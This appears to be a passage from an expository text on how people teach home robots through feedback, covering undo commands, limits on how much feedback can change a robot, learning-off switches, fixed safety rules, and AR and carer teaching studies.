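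Cakmak and Takayama's PR2 had an undo command, which people used to recover when the robot misheard them. Those who had watched the video used it an average of 4.2 times, against 1.8 in each of the other groups. The manual listed the command last, and most people with the tutorial never reached the exercise that used it. One participant found that saying "undo" twice cancelled the first undo instead of going back another step. Every participant had the command, so the experiment couldn't measure how much it helped.

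Undoing a lesson is harder than undoing a command, because later lessons build on it. In the earlier example, an owner's criticism about a magazine and her later praise about a sock moved the robot's weight for the sofa from 0 to −0.5 and then to +0.25. If she withdraws the criticism and the robot adds back the 0.5, the weight becomes 0.75, but it would have been 0.5 if she had never made that comment. To undo the lesson properly, the robot has to store her comments and recalculate everything after the one she withdraws. Restoring an earlier copy of the policy is simpler, but it also erases everything she has taught the robot since.

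Designers can also limit how much feedback can change a robot's behavior. Nexi predicted approval of an action by averaging the feedback from the most similar situations in which it had taken that action before. Feedback from less similar situations counted for less, so a few early punishments would not make it avoid an action completely. The number of examples it averaged grew with the square root of the total, so with 25 examples of an action, it averaged the five most similar. If one of those was a mistaken −1 and the other four were +1, the average would still be +0.6 before any weighting for similarity. Knox and colleagues did not compare this version with one that lacked these protections.

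Nexi's remote had a button that turned learning off, and another that turned learning off and made the robot stay still. A home robot could have a similar switch, so it doesn't learn from a "no" meant for the dog. The owner would have to remember to turn learning back on.

HuGE sets a stricter limit by using people's answers only to steer exploration, and volunteers used it successfully with a simulated robot. An engineer could also set some rules that feedback can't change, such as a maximum speed near people. Mistaken praise could then make the robot choose badly among permitted actions, but it couldn't make a forbidden action acceptable. However, the owner couldn't change a rule that didn't suit her home. For example, a robot with a fixed rule against handling medicine couldn't help the person who asked HomeBody to fetch some.

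### Teaching over several visits

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, so they can't show whether people keep using the help once it is no longer new. *Train your robot in AR* describes an exploratory study of less scripted teaching. People wearing augmented-reality glasses taught a holographic robot simple tasks of their own choosing in a virtual kitchen laid out on an office table. The robot gave feedback, asked clarifying questions and applied what it had learned to new cases. But the virtual kitchen avoided many of the difficulties of a real one.

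Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues plan to run their study with carers of older adults in the Aware Home at Georgia Tech, a more realistic setting. Their August 2026 paper describes the design but gives no results. The carers may be professionals, relatives, friends or neighbours, but must have no experience of robotics or computer science.

One group will make three visits. On the first, a training visit, they will try to break tasks down into skills and then watch videos of an expert doing the same. On the second, they will teach set tasks with help from a language model, augmented reality and replays on the real arms. On the third, they will choose their own tasks. The other group will skip the training visit. The researchers will compare how well the robot does the tasks, how accurately people predict its performance, and how they find the experience.

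The comparison addresses whether training people beforehand is worthwhile when they also get live help. But the trained group will have practiced with the arms for an extra visit, which could improve their teaching even if the videos don't. The researchers plan to adjust for time spent, the number of demonstrations and the number of visits, though this may not fully separate the effects of practice and training. Since both groups get live help, the study also can't measure how much that help contributes.

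The third visit will show what carers want to teach when nobody chooses the task for them. They will answer the language model's questions until they have described a task in enough detail for the model to give useful advice. The carers won't live with the robot between visits, so the study can't show whether they would keep correcting it when they were late for work.
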